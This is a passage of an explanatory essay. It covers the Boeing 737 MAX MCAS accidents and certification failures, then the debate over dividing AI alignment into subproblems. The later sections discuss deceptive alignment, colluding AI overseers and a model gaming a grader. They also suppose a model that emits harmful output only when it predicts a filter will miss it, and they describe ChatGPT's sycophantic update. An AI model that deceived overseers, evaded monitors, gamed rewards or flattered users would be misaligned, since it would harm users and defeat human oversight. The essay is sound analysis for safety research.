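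Boeing restored the force with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were retracted.

Boeing also wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moved the stabiliser.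 The report is harsh on Boeing, but its account of this episode comes from the company's own records. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Each of these decisions solved a local problem. The engines saved fuel, MCAS supplied the missing force, and the short course saved airlines money. But the engines created the need for MCAS, and the training target gave Boeing a reason not to tell pilots about it.

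### How MCAS grew

Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. The tanker version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The MAX version used one sensor at a time and lacked the other two protections.

At first, the MAX version of MCAS was meant only to correct the column force in tight turns at high speed. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly when approaching a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a wider role for MCAS.

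| | Early design | Design in service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct handling in tight turns at high speed | Also correct handling near a stall at low speed |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high G-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Both design changes had good reasons. An aircraft can stall at low speed without any G-force (the extra weight people feel in a tight turn), so MCAS could no longer require it before activating. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so it had to move further to produce the same force.

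But the G-force condition had also protected the aircraft against a bad sensor. In level flight, a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have met both conditions. Once engineers removed the G-force condition, a false reading could activate MCAS by itself, and MCAS could now move the stabiliser about four times as far.

Boeing didn't redo its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had analysed Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds, and then added the low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the panel that examined the certification after the crashes, found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had considered the high-speed case the critical one, so it saw no need for another analysis.

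This was reasonable for a single small movement, because the stabiliser is more powerful at high speed. But a movement made at low speed can remain in place while the aircraft accelerates. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the aircraft starts to dive, the same 2.5 degrees pushes the nose down harder as the speed rises.

### What one bad sensor did

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose. If the left one reads far too high just after take-off, the captain's control column starts to shake to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct their airspeed and altitude measurements, so both measurements soon differ between the captain's and the first officer's instruments, and an alert appears for each. Another alert was meant to warn the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional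 angle-of-attack display.

When the crew retracts the flaps, MCAS starts to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The full 2.5-degree movement takes a little over nine seconds.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. It often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The panel found no studies that supported these times, and it cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. In a simulator in 2012, before the redesign made MCAS stronger, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and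 Infrastructure, Boeing repeatedly mentioned this result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS by moving the stabiliser themselves with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

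That assumption demanded a lot of pilots. With the flaps up, their switches moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second, so they needed 12.5 seconds to reverse a full activation. A pilot who pressed the switch for eight seconds would recover 1.6 degrees and leave 0.9. After three rounds like that, the stabiliser would be 2.7 degrees out of position. Under the early limit of 0.6 degrees, three seconds on the switch would have fully reversed each activation. The larger movement therefore made repeated activations much more dangerous.

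The crew could also stop MCAS with two cutout switches, but Boeing had changed what these switches did. On the 737 NG, pilots could cut off the automatic commands and keep their own electric trim, but on the MAX, using the switches cut off both, so pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and the stabiliser moves further out of position. Boeing's figures, requested by the FAA's Technical Advisory Board after the crashes, showed that turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational ranges.

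### The two accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. The crash killed all 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). MCAS had activated more than 20 times. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

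Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report. They called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate", according to The Phnom Penh Post, and noted that the manual and the training did not mention the system. They also faulted the airline, whose mechanics had not caught the bad sensor even though the aircraft had been hard to control on its previous flight. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) listed a lack of proper pilot training among the major contributors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes Boeing as the catalyst of an accident that would not have happened without the other factors.

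On that previous flight, the crew had used the cutout switches and reached their destination. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose the problem and handle it with existing procedures, though one success was weak evidence that most crews would cope. The agency still considered the hazard urgent, and nine days after the crash it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure.

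On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. After take-off, its left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, which is impossible in a normal climb. The first officer tried to trim the aircraft manually and told the captain that it wasn't working.

Ethiopia's investigators concluded in their final report, published in December 2022, that the most probable cause of the crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about the crew, who in its view had not made adequate use of electric trim or controlled the engines' thrust. The French investigation agency, the BEA, also criticised the report's treatment of the crew's performance. The Ethiopians blamed the false readings on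 an electrical fault, but the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

Both sides could be right about the crew, since better flying might have saved an aircraft that should not have put its pilots in that position. Designers mainly need to know how much they may rely on the crew. If pilots saved the aircraft 99 times out of 100, a false sensor reading could cause this emergency once in 10 million flight hours and still meet the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. Only one of the three crews in these cases landed safely. At that success rate, the emergency could occur only once in about 670 million hours. Three cases are far too few to estimate the true rate, but unless nearly every crew would succeed, the sensor had to be extraordinarily reliable.

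### Why a review of changes missed the problem

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the Changed Product Rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems were integrated, or how people would interact with them. Boeing separately presented each change and the areas it affected, and showed that each met the relevant regulation. The panel found that Boeing mostly analysed risks for individual changes or subsystems, and did not analyse them for the aircraft as a whole.

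A review can follow the rule and still miss a hazard, as the angle-of-attack sensors show. Boeing hadn't changed them since the 737 NG and MCAS didn't affect them, so they were neither a change nor an area affected by one. But they affected MCAS, and a fault that used to cause false warnings could now make MCAS move the tail. The panel recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change". Similarly, a programmer would need to check both which functions depend on the edited code and whether the data that code depends on is reliable enough for the new use.

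Boeing also missed the danger because its analysis of sensor failures concentrated on the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor was lost while the other gave false readings. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It had not separately examined false readings from one sensor while the other still worked. If each fault had a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight and the two were independent, the combination would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, making a single false reading 100,000 times more likely. MCAS made this more common fault dangerous, and Boeing could not see that by analyzing only the combination.

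No one tested the alarms and the moving stabiliser together, as a crew would experience them. Boeing reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading, although pilots of those aircraft didn't also have to counteract MCAS. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing a review of how crews would use it, so no one designed tests for that purpose.

The FAA was poorly placed to find these connections itself. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on certification under delegated authority. FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual or difficult features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about the wider role of MCAS, and that FAA staff had observed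 the system in flight tests. The panel accepted that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but found the information so scattered among documents and separate groups that its implications were hard to see. It thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the hinged surfaces that pilots move with the column.

### Would ordinary methods have been enough?

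A supporter of the decomposition view could reply that engineers didn't need a new theory of safety to question a system that relied on one sensor. Aircraft designers have long used voting between sensors and limits on what software can do. The panel agreed that existing guidance included such techniques and that Boeing had missed an opportunity to use them. Boeing also didn't follow its own instructions for safe design, because it relied on the pilot before trying to remove the hazard or add a warning.

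Boeing employees had even asked the right questions. In December 2015, an employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether one faulty sensor could cause trouble for MCAS. In June 2016, someone else asked what would happen if the sensor data was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Five days later, an engineer discussed a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations. The engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue.

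This evidence strongly supports the reply, but the ordinary methods also depend on what analysts put into them. Boeing had classed a false activation as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, so the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Boeing could instead comply by showing a probability of 10⁻⁷. It reached that figure by multiplying the probability of the system failing by 10⁻³, for the chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range. This allowed the system to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit. The panel said the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

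The classification relied in turn on a pilot who responded within four seconds and fully reversed each activation. To judge whether that was realistic, an analyst had to consider the shaking column, the conflicting instruments, the speed of the trim switches and the low-speed redesign together. Ordinary methods would have been enough for this combined analysis, which aircraft certification is supposed to include. The accidents are therefore good evidence against approving a series of changes one at a time and assuming that someone has analyzed the whole, but not against dividing hazards among components from the top down.

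### The 2020 redesign

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told Boeing to correct the flight-control software, and Boeing began with the obvious local fix, changing when MCAS activated and reset. As reviews and tests continued, the FAA widened the work to include how MCAS operated within the whole Speed Trim System. By November 2020, when the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again, it had a list of seven safety items.

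| Safety item | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft |
| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the alarms together | Software changes, eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
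| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | Boeing made it standard |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabiliser | The two flight-control computers monitor each other |
| Nobody caught the calibration error in the Lion Air sensor | Repairers make an extra independent check, and airlines tested the sensors on every MAX before it returned to service |

The sensor comparison has to allow for harmless differences between the two sides of the nose and still detect real faults. Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5 degrees based on the sensors' tolerances and the airflow around the aircraft. Smaller errors can still pass, so the software uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the sensors show 4 and 8 degrees and the previous result was 5, it uses 5. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose reading swings up and down by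 a few degrees.

With only two sensors, the software often can't tell which one is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because MCAS can switch off for the rest of the flight. FAA pilots confirmed in flight tests that the MAX could continue and land safely after losing both MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System. Schiaparelli's designers had a harder problem, because their module couldn't land without its radar.

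If one sensor has an electrical fault that the aircraft can detect, MCAS keeps working with the other. A second, independent failure on the same flight could then activate MCAS falsely, though the FAA considered this extremely improbable. Even then, MCAS could give only one command, so the redesign limits the damage when the sensor comparison can't help.

### The stabiliser failure that had nothing to do with MCAS

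The computer fault is the best evidence for widening the review. In May 2019, the Technical Advisory Board examined how Boeing and its supplier Collins Aerospace had developed the new software and found no problems with the process. But its members assumed the system's requirements were complete. A more detailed safety analysis led Boeing to change those requirements, and Collins had to change the software again. Like Mars Polar Lander's programmers, Collins could follow its specification exactly and still produce flawed software if the specification was inadequate.

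During certification tests, engineers simulated faults in the processor and memory of a flight-control computer. Two of these faults, though very unlikely, made the stabiliser push the nose down in a way the FAA found unacceptable. Boeing reclassified them as catastrophic, according to the FAA's board. Comparing the angle-of-attack sensors and improving the rules for activating MCAS wouldn't have prevented this, because the faulty computer could send a command to the stabiliser without following those rules, even when the sensors were working perfectly.

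Boeing responded with the *cross-computer trim monitor*. Each of the two flight-control computers calculates the command the stabiliser should receive and compares it with what both computers are sending. If the other computer's command differs from this calculation for a total of one second, the monitoring computer takes over and blocks it. The stabiliser moves about 0.27 degrees in one second at the MCAS rate, so the aircraft no longer depends on a pilot reacting quickly.

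The monitor then caused an interaction of its own. During flight tests, a warning light came on because the two computers were using slightly different data. Boeing revised the software so that the light came on only as intended. To avoid other false alarms, it also made the standby computer use some commands from the active one. But a fault could corrupt those shared commands and cause errors in both computers, so Boeing added another monitor to check them. Engineers who add a cross-check have to balance the false alarms that sometimes occur when computers use separate data against the risk that computers sharing data will make the same mistake.

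The wider review also found that some of the wires that control the stabiliser were too close together to meet a 2007 rule meant to stop a single electrical fault from creating a hazard. Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 areas. The rule had applied to the MAX from the start, so the original certification had missed this problem as well.

These discoveries support reviewing the whole stabiliser system, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the wider scope. FAA staff also spent more than 60,000 hours on the redesign, and the FAA handled all MCAS-related approvals itself. A narrow review with the same staff and determination might have found the wiring fault. It would have been less likely to find the computer faults, because reviewers trying only to stop false MCAS activations would have had no reason to simulate such faults.

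### Changing the rules for changed aircraft

The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked regulators to reverse the usual assumption and treat the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics, as affected by a change until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. No such criteria existed for the 737, and the FAA's guidance did not count a change in software or in the crew's role as substantial enough to require a new certificate.

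The panel said the depth of each review should be proportional to the change's effect on the whole aircraft. This is sensible, since nobody can analyse every new reading light as thoroughly as a new flight control, but engineers have to estimate that effect before doing the analysis. Boeing thought MCAS was a modest extension of an existing function, and that estimate helped the company avoid the scrutiny that would have proved the estimate wrong. Such a mistake is harder to make when a review starts by assuming that the change affects everything, because the manufacturer then has to justify leaving anything out.

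The United States has made some of these changes. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and directs the agency to revise how it approves changed aircraft. In 2022 Congress ordered further improvements to the MAX, including another source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. In 2024 the FAA updated its general rule and guidance on system safety, 23 years after a working group had recommended changes. The panel had called the old guidance "geriatric". Another 2024 rule requires manufacturers to have formal safety management systems in place by 2027.

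As of 2026, it is too early to judge the reforms by their results. The FAA approved the first MAXs before any of the reforms, and a better certification process will show its value mainly in aircraft that go through it from the beginning. Regulators could measure that value by counting the hazardous interactions found after certification. They would need to adjust for hours flown, because some interactions appear only in rare events.

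The LEAP-1B smoke, which was discovered only after two bird strikes, is an interaction of that kind. The FAA's long review before the MAX returned to service focused on the flight controls, because those had caused the crashes. Even a review of the whole stabiliser system would not have covered the air in the cockpit. Engineers who asked what the new engines affected could have traced their effects on the cockpit air as well as on the control column, the stabiliser and MCAS.

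## Can AI alignment be split into separately solvable problems?

A reviewer of the 737 MAX could list the aircraft's systems and ask which ones the new engines affected. A trained network has no such list of parts, so alignment researchers mostly divide up the alignment problem rather than the network. They disagree about where to divide it, and some doubt that this approach can make AI safe. Their positions resemble the engineers' four views, but the researchers have no long accident record to test them against.

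### Why researchers split the problem

Designing a safe AI involves many choices. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues that splitting the problem means the numbers of combinations to search for each part are added instead of multiplied. For example, six choices with ten options each make a million possible designs. If three choices affect only one subproblem and the other three affect only another, a researcher can search the two groups separately and examine just 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 combinations.

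Splitting the problem saves less work if the subproblems share choices. If two of the six choices affect both subproblems, the researcher must repeat both searches for each of the 100 settings of those two. Each repeat covers 100 + 100 combinations, so the total is 20,000. With four shared choices, the total is 200,000.

Sharing is hard to avoid even in a simplified AI. The same post describes a hypothetical one with a model of the world, a general search procedure and a "targeting process" that decides what the search should aim for. The author focuses on the targeting process but accepts that it is entangled with the other two. For example, if the AI's goal must survive a change in how the AI describes the world, the world model has to be able to describe things at several levels of detail.

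A commenter on *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)* proposed judging a split by whether each subproblem involves only a few components of the system, ideally one. These components are parts of the training process, including the training data, the objective, the network's architecture, its initial weights and the algorithm that adjusts them.

Researchers often distinguish *outer alignment*, finding a training objective that captures what people want, from *inner alignment*, getting the trained model to pursue that objective. By the reader's test, outer alignment should depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the architecture, initial weights and algorithm. One team could then improve the objective without undoing another team's work. The reader thought neither subproblem passed this test yet.

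One person replied that splitting a problem can be useful even if the pieces never combine into a solution. They gave the example of logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its inventor first found systems that each had one desirable property, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no parts that correspond to the original subproblems.

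This is a good argument for splitting research, but a weaker one for splitting a product. The inventor learned from the early systems what was possible, and nobody had to combine them. Mathematicians could also prove that the final method had every property at once. A company that combines separate solutions in a chatbot has no such proof, so it needs something closer to the first reader's test.

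### Two plans that don't mix

*Refactoring Alignment* compares two plans for aligning an AI. In one, researchers give the model a goal that is good for people and make sure it can achieve that goal in new situations. In the other, they choose an objective that gives good results in training, then make sure the model also behaves acceptably elsewhere.

Combining one piece from each plan can fail even if each piece meets its own criterion. For example, a model might have a goal that is good for people and perform well on its training objective in a wide range of situations. It could still be bad at achieving its own goal and very good at achieving a training objective that people wouldn't want. The post's author called this "a little bit of gear-grinding", but expected anyone who could do both to be in a good position. A supporter of the decomposition view would blame the interface, because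 the two pieces refer to different objectives.

A local improvement can make matters worse. Suppose an AI could tamper with the machinery that computes its reward. A training update that teaches it to expect a high reward from tampering makes its predictions more accurate, which some researchers would have to count as better inner alignment. But the update also makes the AI more likely to tamper.

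### Turner's objection to inner and outer alignment

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner criticised a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what people want very accurately, then train the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks each step may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

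The first step is a problem because a model that optimizes only for its grade will look for ways to get a high grade it doesn't deserve. Suppose developers want diamonds and grade each plan by how many diamonds an expert thinks it would produce. The model will then choose a plan that fools the expert over one that produces diamonds. Turner was 95% confident that such graders would always have weaknesses of this kind.

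The two subproblems therefore interact. Suppose a grader is right about all but one of a million plans, and mistakenly gives that one a perfect mark. A model that considers ten plans at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, while a model that searches all million for the best mark is certain to find it, and will choose it if no other plan has a perfect mark. Better inner alignment, combined with a more thorough search, makes the same small error in the objective far more dangerous.

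Turner also argues that an objective need not describe the goal developers want the model to have. Training uses the objective to adjust the network's weights, as a sculptor uses a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Turner cites humans as evidence that complete inner alignment is unnecessary, arguing that people acquired their values without learning to care only about the brain's reward signals.

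The argument about undeserved marks is convincing for a model that searches for the highest mark. The argument from humans is weaker, because they are a single example, and people with ordinary human values have done terrible things when they had enough power. Developers who accept the chisel comparison still need to know how training will shape their model, so Turner may have replaced two hard problems with one of unknown difficulty.

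Turner objected to some versions of the split between inner and outer alignment more than others, and accepted that the terms have some uses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, doesn't think anyone can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. He uses the terms mostly to describe the two steps of a plan. A developer who has completed both steps would therefore have no separate inner and outer parts to inspect or replace.

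### Can parts explain a complex system?

Some AI safety researchers doubt any analysis that studies parts separately and then combines the results. They argue that separating the parts of a complex system distorts the properties under study, and that examining the parts in pairs isn't enough either. They count trained networks, the companies that build them and the research community itself as complex systems. They advise pursuing many lines of research at once and improving the surrounding conditions, particularly safety culture. They still think individual researchers should specialise, but they reject the idea that success in one area could be enough.

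A critic replied that explaining a system by its parts doesn't require the parts' effects to add up. Models of epidemics are an example. In a simple one,

new infections per day = *k* × (infected people) × (people who can catch the disease).

Doubling either group doubles the new infections, and doubling both quadruples them. The model handles this interaction well because the equation includes it. The critic accepted that such methods may give only statistical answers.

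The critic is right that interactions don't rule out analysis. But the epidemic model works because two numbers and a constant capture most of what matters. Researchers already have the exact equation for a neural network, but it contains billions of numbers, so they need to find out whether a much shorter description would predict the behaviour they care about.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a strict standard for such a description. ARC is concerned with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. ARC argues that deception, like all thinking, lies in how components interact rather than in any one of them. An investigator could check every neuron, find each one harmless, and still miss the deception. The pieces must therefore be both simple and independent, so that they can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Single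 neurons fail this test because their behaviour, though simple, is correlated. Aircraft engineers can sometimes create independence, for example by giving two channels separate power supplies.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Critics from system safety think alignment researchers are studying too small a system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and gives the example of software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the software until its predictions pass a fairness test. But if police already make too many arrests in some neighbourhoods, they may keep doing so when they use it. The new arrests then become training data for the next version.

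In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe argued that the methods the report covers mostly make a model's output more reliable. Following Leveson, he distinguished reliability from safety. A facial-recognition system that works perfectly can still help someone persecute a minority. A weather model that is often wrong can be safe to use in aviation because new measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe concluded that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation".

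Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, classify alignment as a property of a component. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish that a system is safe. In their view, treating a large model as a single component doesn't help, because it contains a vast number of components and human decisions.

One of their examples is a program that chose patients for extra medical care by using the cost of their past care to estimate how ill they were. American hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. An alignment researcher would call this a failure of outer alignment, because cost was a bad proxy for illness. The two groups' views may therefore be more similar than they sound. But nobody could have found the mistake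 by studying the model alone, since it depended on a fact about American healthcare.

Dobbe argues that designers should set safety goals for the whole system and then translate them into requirements for the model. Aircraft certification follows much the same order. He therefore mainly objects to starting with the model, and his argument leaves room for dividing the work once the system's goals are set.

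### Models that pursue harmful ends

The critics' argument less clearly covers a model that itself pursues something harmful. Kroll and colleagues set this case aside, rejecting questions of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly when such questions distract from how components interact in real systems. That may be a reasonable priority, but it doesn't establish whether the argument applies to such a model.

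The harm an AI model can do depends on the system around it, since a model with harmful goals and no connection to anything can't hurt anyone. But that system is less dependable than it would be for an ordinary component such as a valve, because a capable model with harmful goals might try to gain more access, or behave well whenever it detects a test.

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in a million requests, and a filter misses one dangerous output in 1,000. If the misses are random, one request in a billion leads to harm. If the model produces dangerous outputs only when it correctly predicts that the filter will miss them, one request in a million leads to harm. The filter then provides no protection, even though it performs as well as before on a standard test.

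System safety covers models that pursue harmful ends, because in Leveson's account a controller needs the right goal, which such a model lacks. The usual remedies, such as better feedback, are harder to apply because the model may be the source of the feedback and have a reason to falsify it. Engineers' experience with sensors that fail by accident is a poor guide to this problem, and security experts' experience with dishonest employees may be a better one.

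So the critics are right that a model's good intentions can't guarantee safety. But good intentions may be necessary once a model is capable enough to get around the constraints people place on it. For a weak model with little access, a well-designed system could be enough without them.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Many AI companies and researchers now rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards in case some fail. As in aircraft, this provides little benefit if the same condition defeats them all. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and considered whether each of seven conditions might defeat them:

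- **Cost:** developers won't pay for the technique or accept a less capable AI.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AIs that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
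- **Hard checking:** judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

Their discussion sometimes differs from their own summary table, for example on whether deception could defeat iterated amplification. The entries below follow the discussion.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
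|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the highly rated ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI gives the ratings, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, bad generalisation; perhaps cost |
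| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result | Cost, deception, collusion, bad generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but has no goals to pursue | Cost, capability; perhaps collusion |

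Bad generalisation may cause six of the seven techniques to fail. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest to add to current training methods, and they share five failure conditions. Any condition on the list that makes human feedback fail may also make the other two fail, so a company that used all three could have much less protection than it seems.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since bad generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. They note that nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose AI, or that the two techniques are compatible. They also recommend that researchers favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over somewhat more dependable ones with common weaknesses.

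That advice makes sense, but a technique that still works under a condition doesn't necessarily protect against it. A flood won't damage a smoke alarm on the ceiling, but the alarm won't keep the water out. Dung and Mai consider collusion irrelevant to representation engineering, which is a reason to think the technique would still work if AIs colluded, but not that it would stop them from colluding.

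Cost also differs from the other conditions because it can keep developers from using a technique at all. Scientist AI and representation engineering look like an even better pair because they share no definite weakness in the table. But if developers won't pay for Scientist AI, they will have only representation engineering, which deception alone could defeat. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, could develop the expensive techniques.

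A second technique can still help if it shares a weakness with the first, because a condition that may defeat both will sometimes defeat only one. Dung and Mai don't estimate how often that would happen. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement of each technique and on a literature that is still limited. For example, evidence that models pretend to be aligned was tentative when they wrote. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that operate outside the model, which may have different weaknesses.

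### Applying STPA to machine learning

STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, lets researchers study an AI model together with its surroundings. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it for AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They tried it on systems that used linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative models, and found that its main steps still worked with a few changes. Mylius (2025) has used STPA to look for hazards in the most advanced AI systems.

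Dobbe's account of a Dutch scandal shows what this kind of analysis can find. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud over childcare benefits, and the government had used a system that classified people by risk. Many families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe checked the system against the four things that a controller needs in Leveson's account:

| Condition | What went wrong |
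|---|---|
| Goals and constraints | No safeguards protected families from a wrong accusation |
| Ability to act | The system informed decisions about real households |
| Ability to observe | It used illegitimate inputs |
| Model of the process | It took no account of what an accusation would do to a family |

The system had too much ability to act, given how badly it met the other conditions. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but the families it still wrongly accused would have needed a quick way to challenge the decision. Dobbe analysed the case after the harm was known, so the analysis is no better evidence for the method than Leveson's explanations of past accidents.

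STPA is harder to apply to what happens inside an AI model. An analyst has to describe each controller's process model, and no one can yet reliably read one from a large network. The analyst can still list dangerous commands the AI might give and design constraints around them, but will have trouble explaining why it might give them. Interpretability research could help explain this, so STPA and interpretability depend on each other more than their supporters' arguments suggest.

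### What researchers could measure

Researchers could measure how far the subproblems overlap by changing one component of training at a time, such as the architecture or the objective, and recording which measures of alignment change. If most changes affected only one or two measures, separate teams could do much of the work. If most affected nearly all of them, the number of designs to search in the search example would stay close to a million.

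Turner's disagreement with supporters of the two-step plan depends partly on whether training makes models care about marks for their own sake. Researchers could test this by giving a model chances to earn high marks in ways that plainly defeat the purpose of a task, then checking whether it takes those chances more often as training continues, including when it has reason to think nobody will notice.

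The system-safety critics expect harm to depend largely on how people use a model, while researchers who worry about deception expect some models to be dangerous in many settings. To test these expectations, researchers could put several models into several simulated workplaces and record the harm in every combination. They could then estimate how much of the variation in harm came from the models, the workplaces and particular pairings of the two. The simulations would have to be realistic, because a deceptive model might behave well if it recognised them.

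Researchers could test alignment techniques for shared failures much as Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs. They would apply each technique to copies of the same model, give every copy the same difficult cases, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent. The results might not hold for much more capable models, though, and a large increase in capability is one of the conditions that may cause five of Dung and Mai's seven techniques to fail.

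## AI products in which separate changes combined badly

Companies that sell AI models combine changes every time they update a product. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three episodes in which the changes passed their tests but the product still got worse. Outsiders can't check most of the details because each company was writing about its own mistakes, but both gave enough detail to ask whether the changes interacted, one exposed an older fault, or several separate regressions overlapped.

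### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's teams often test many small changes to the training process independently, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and developers choose the weight of each.

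OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

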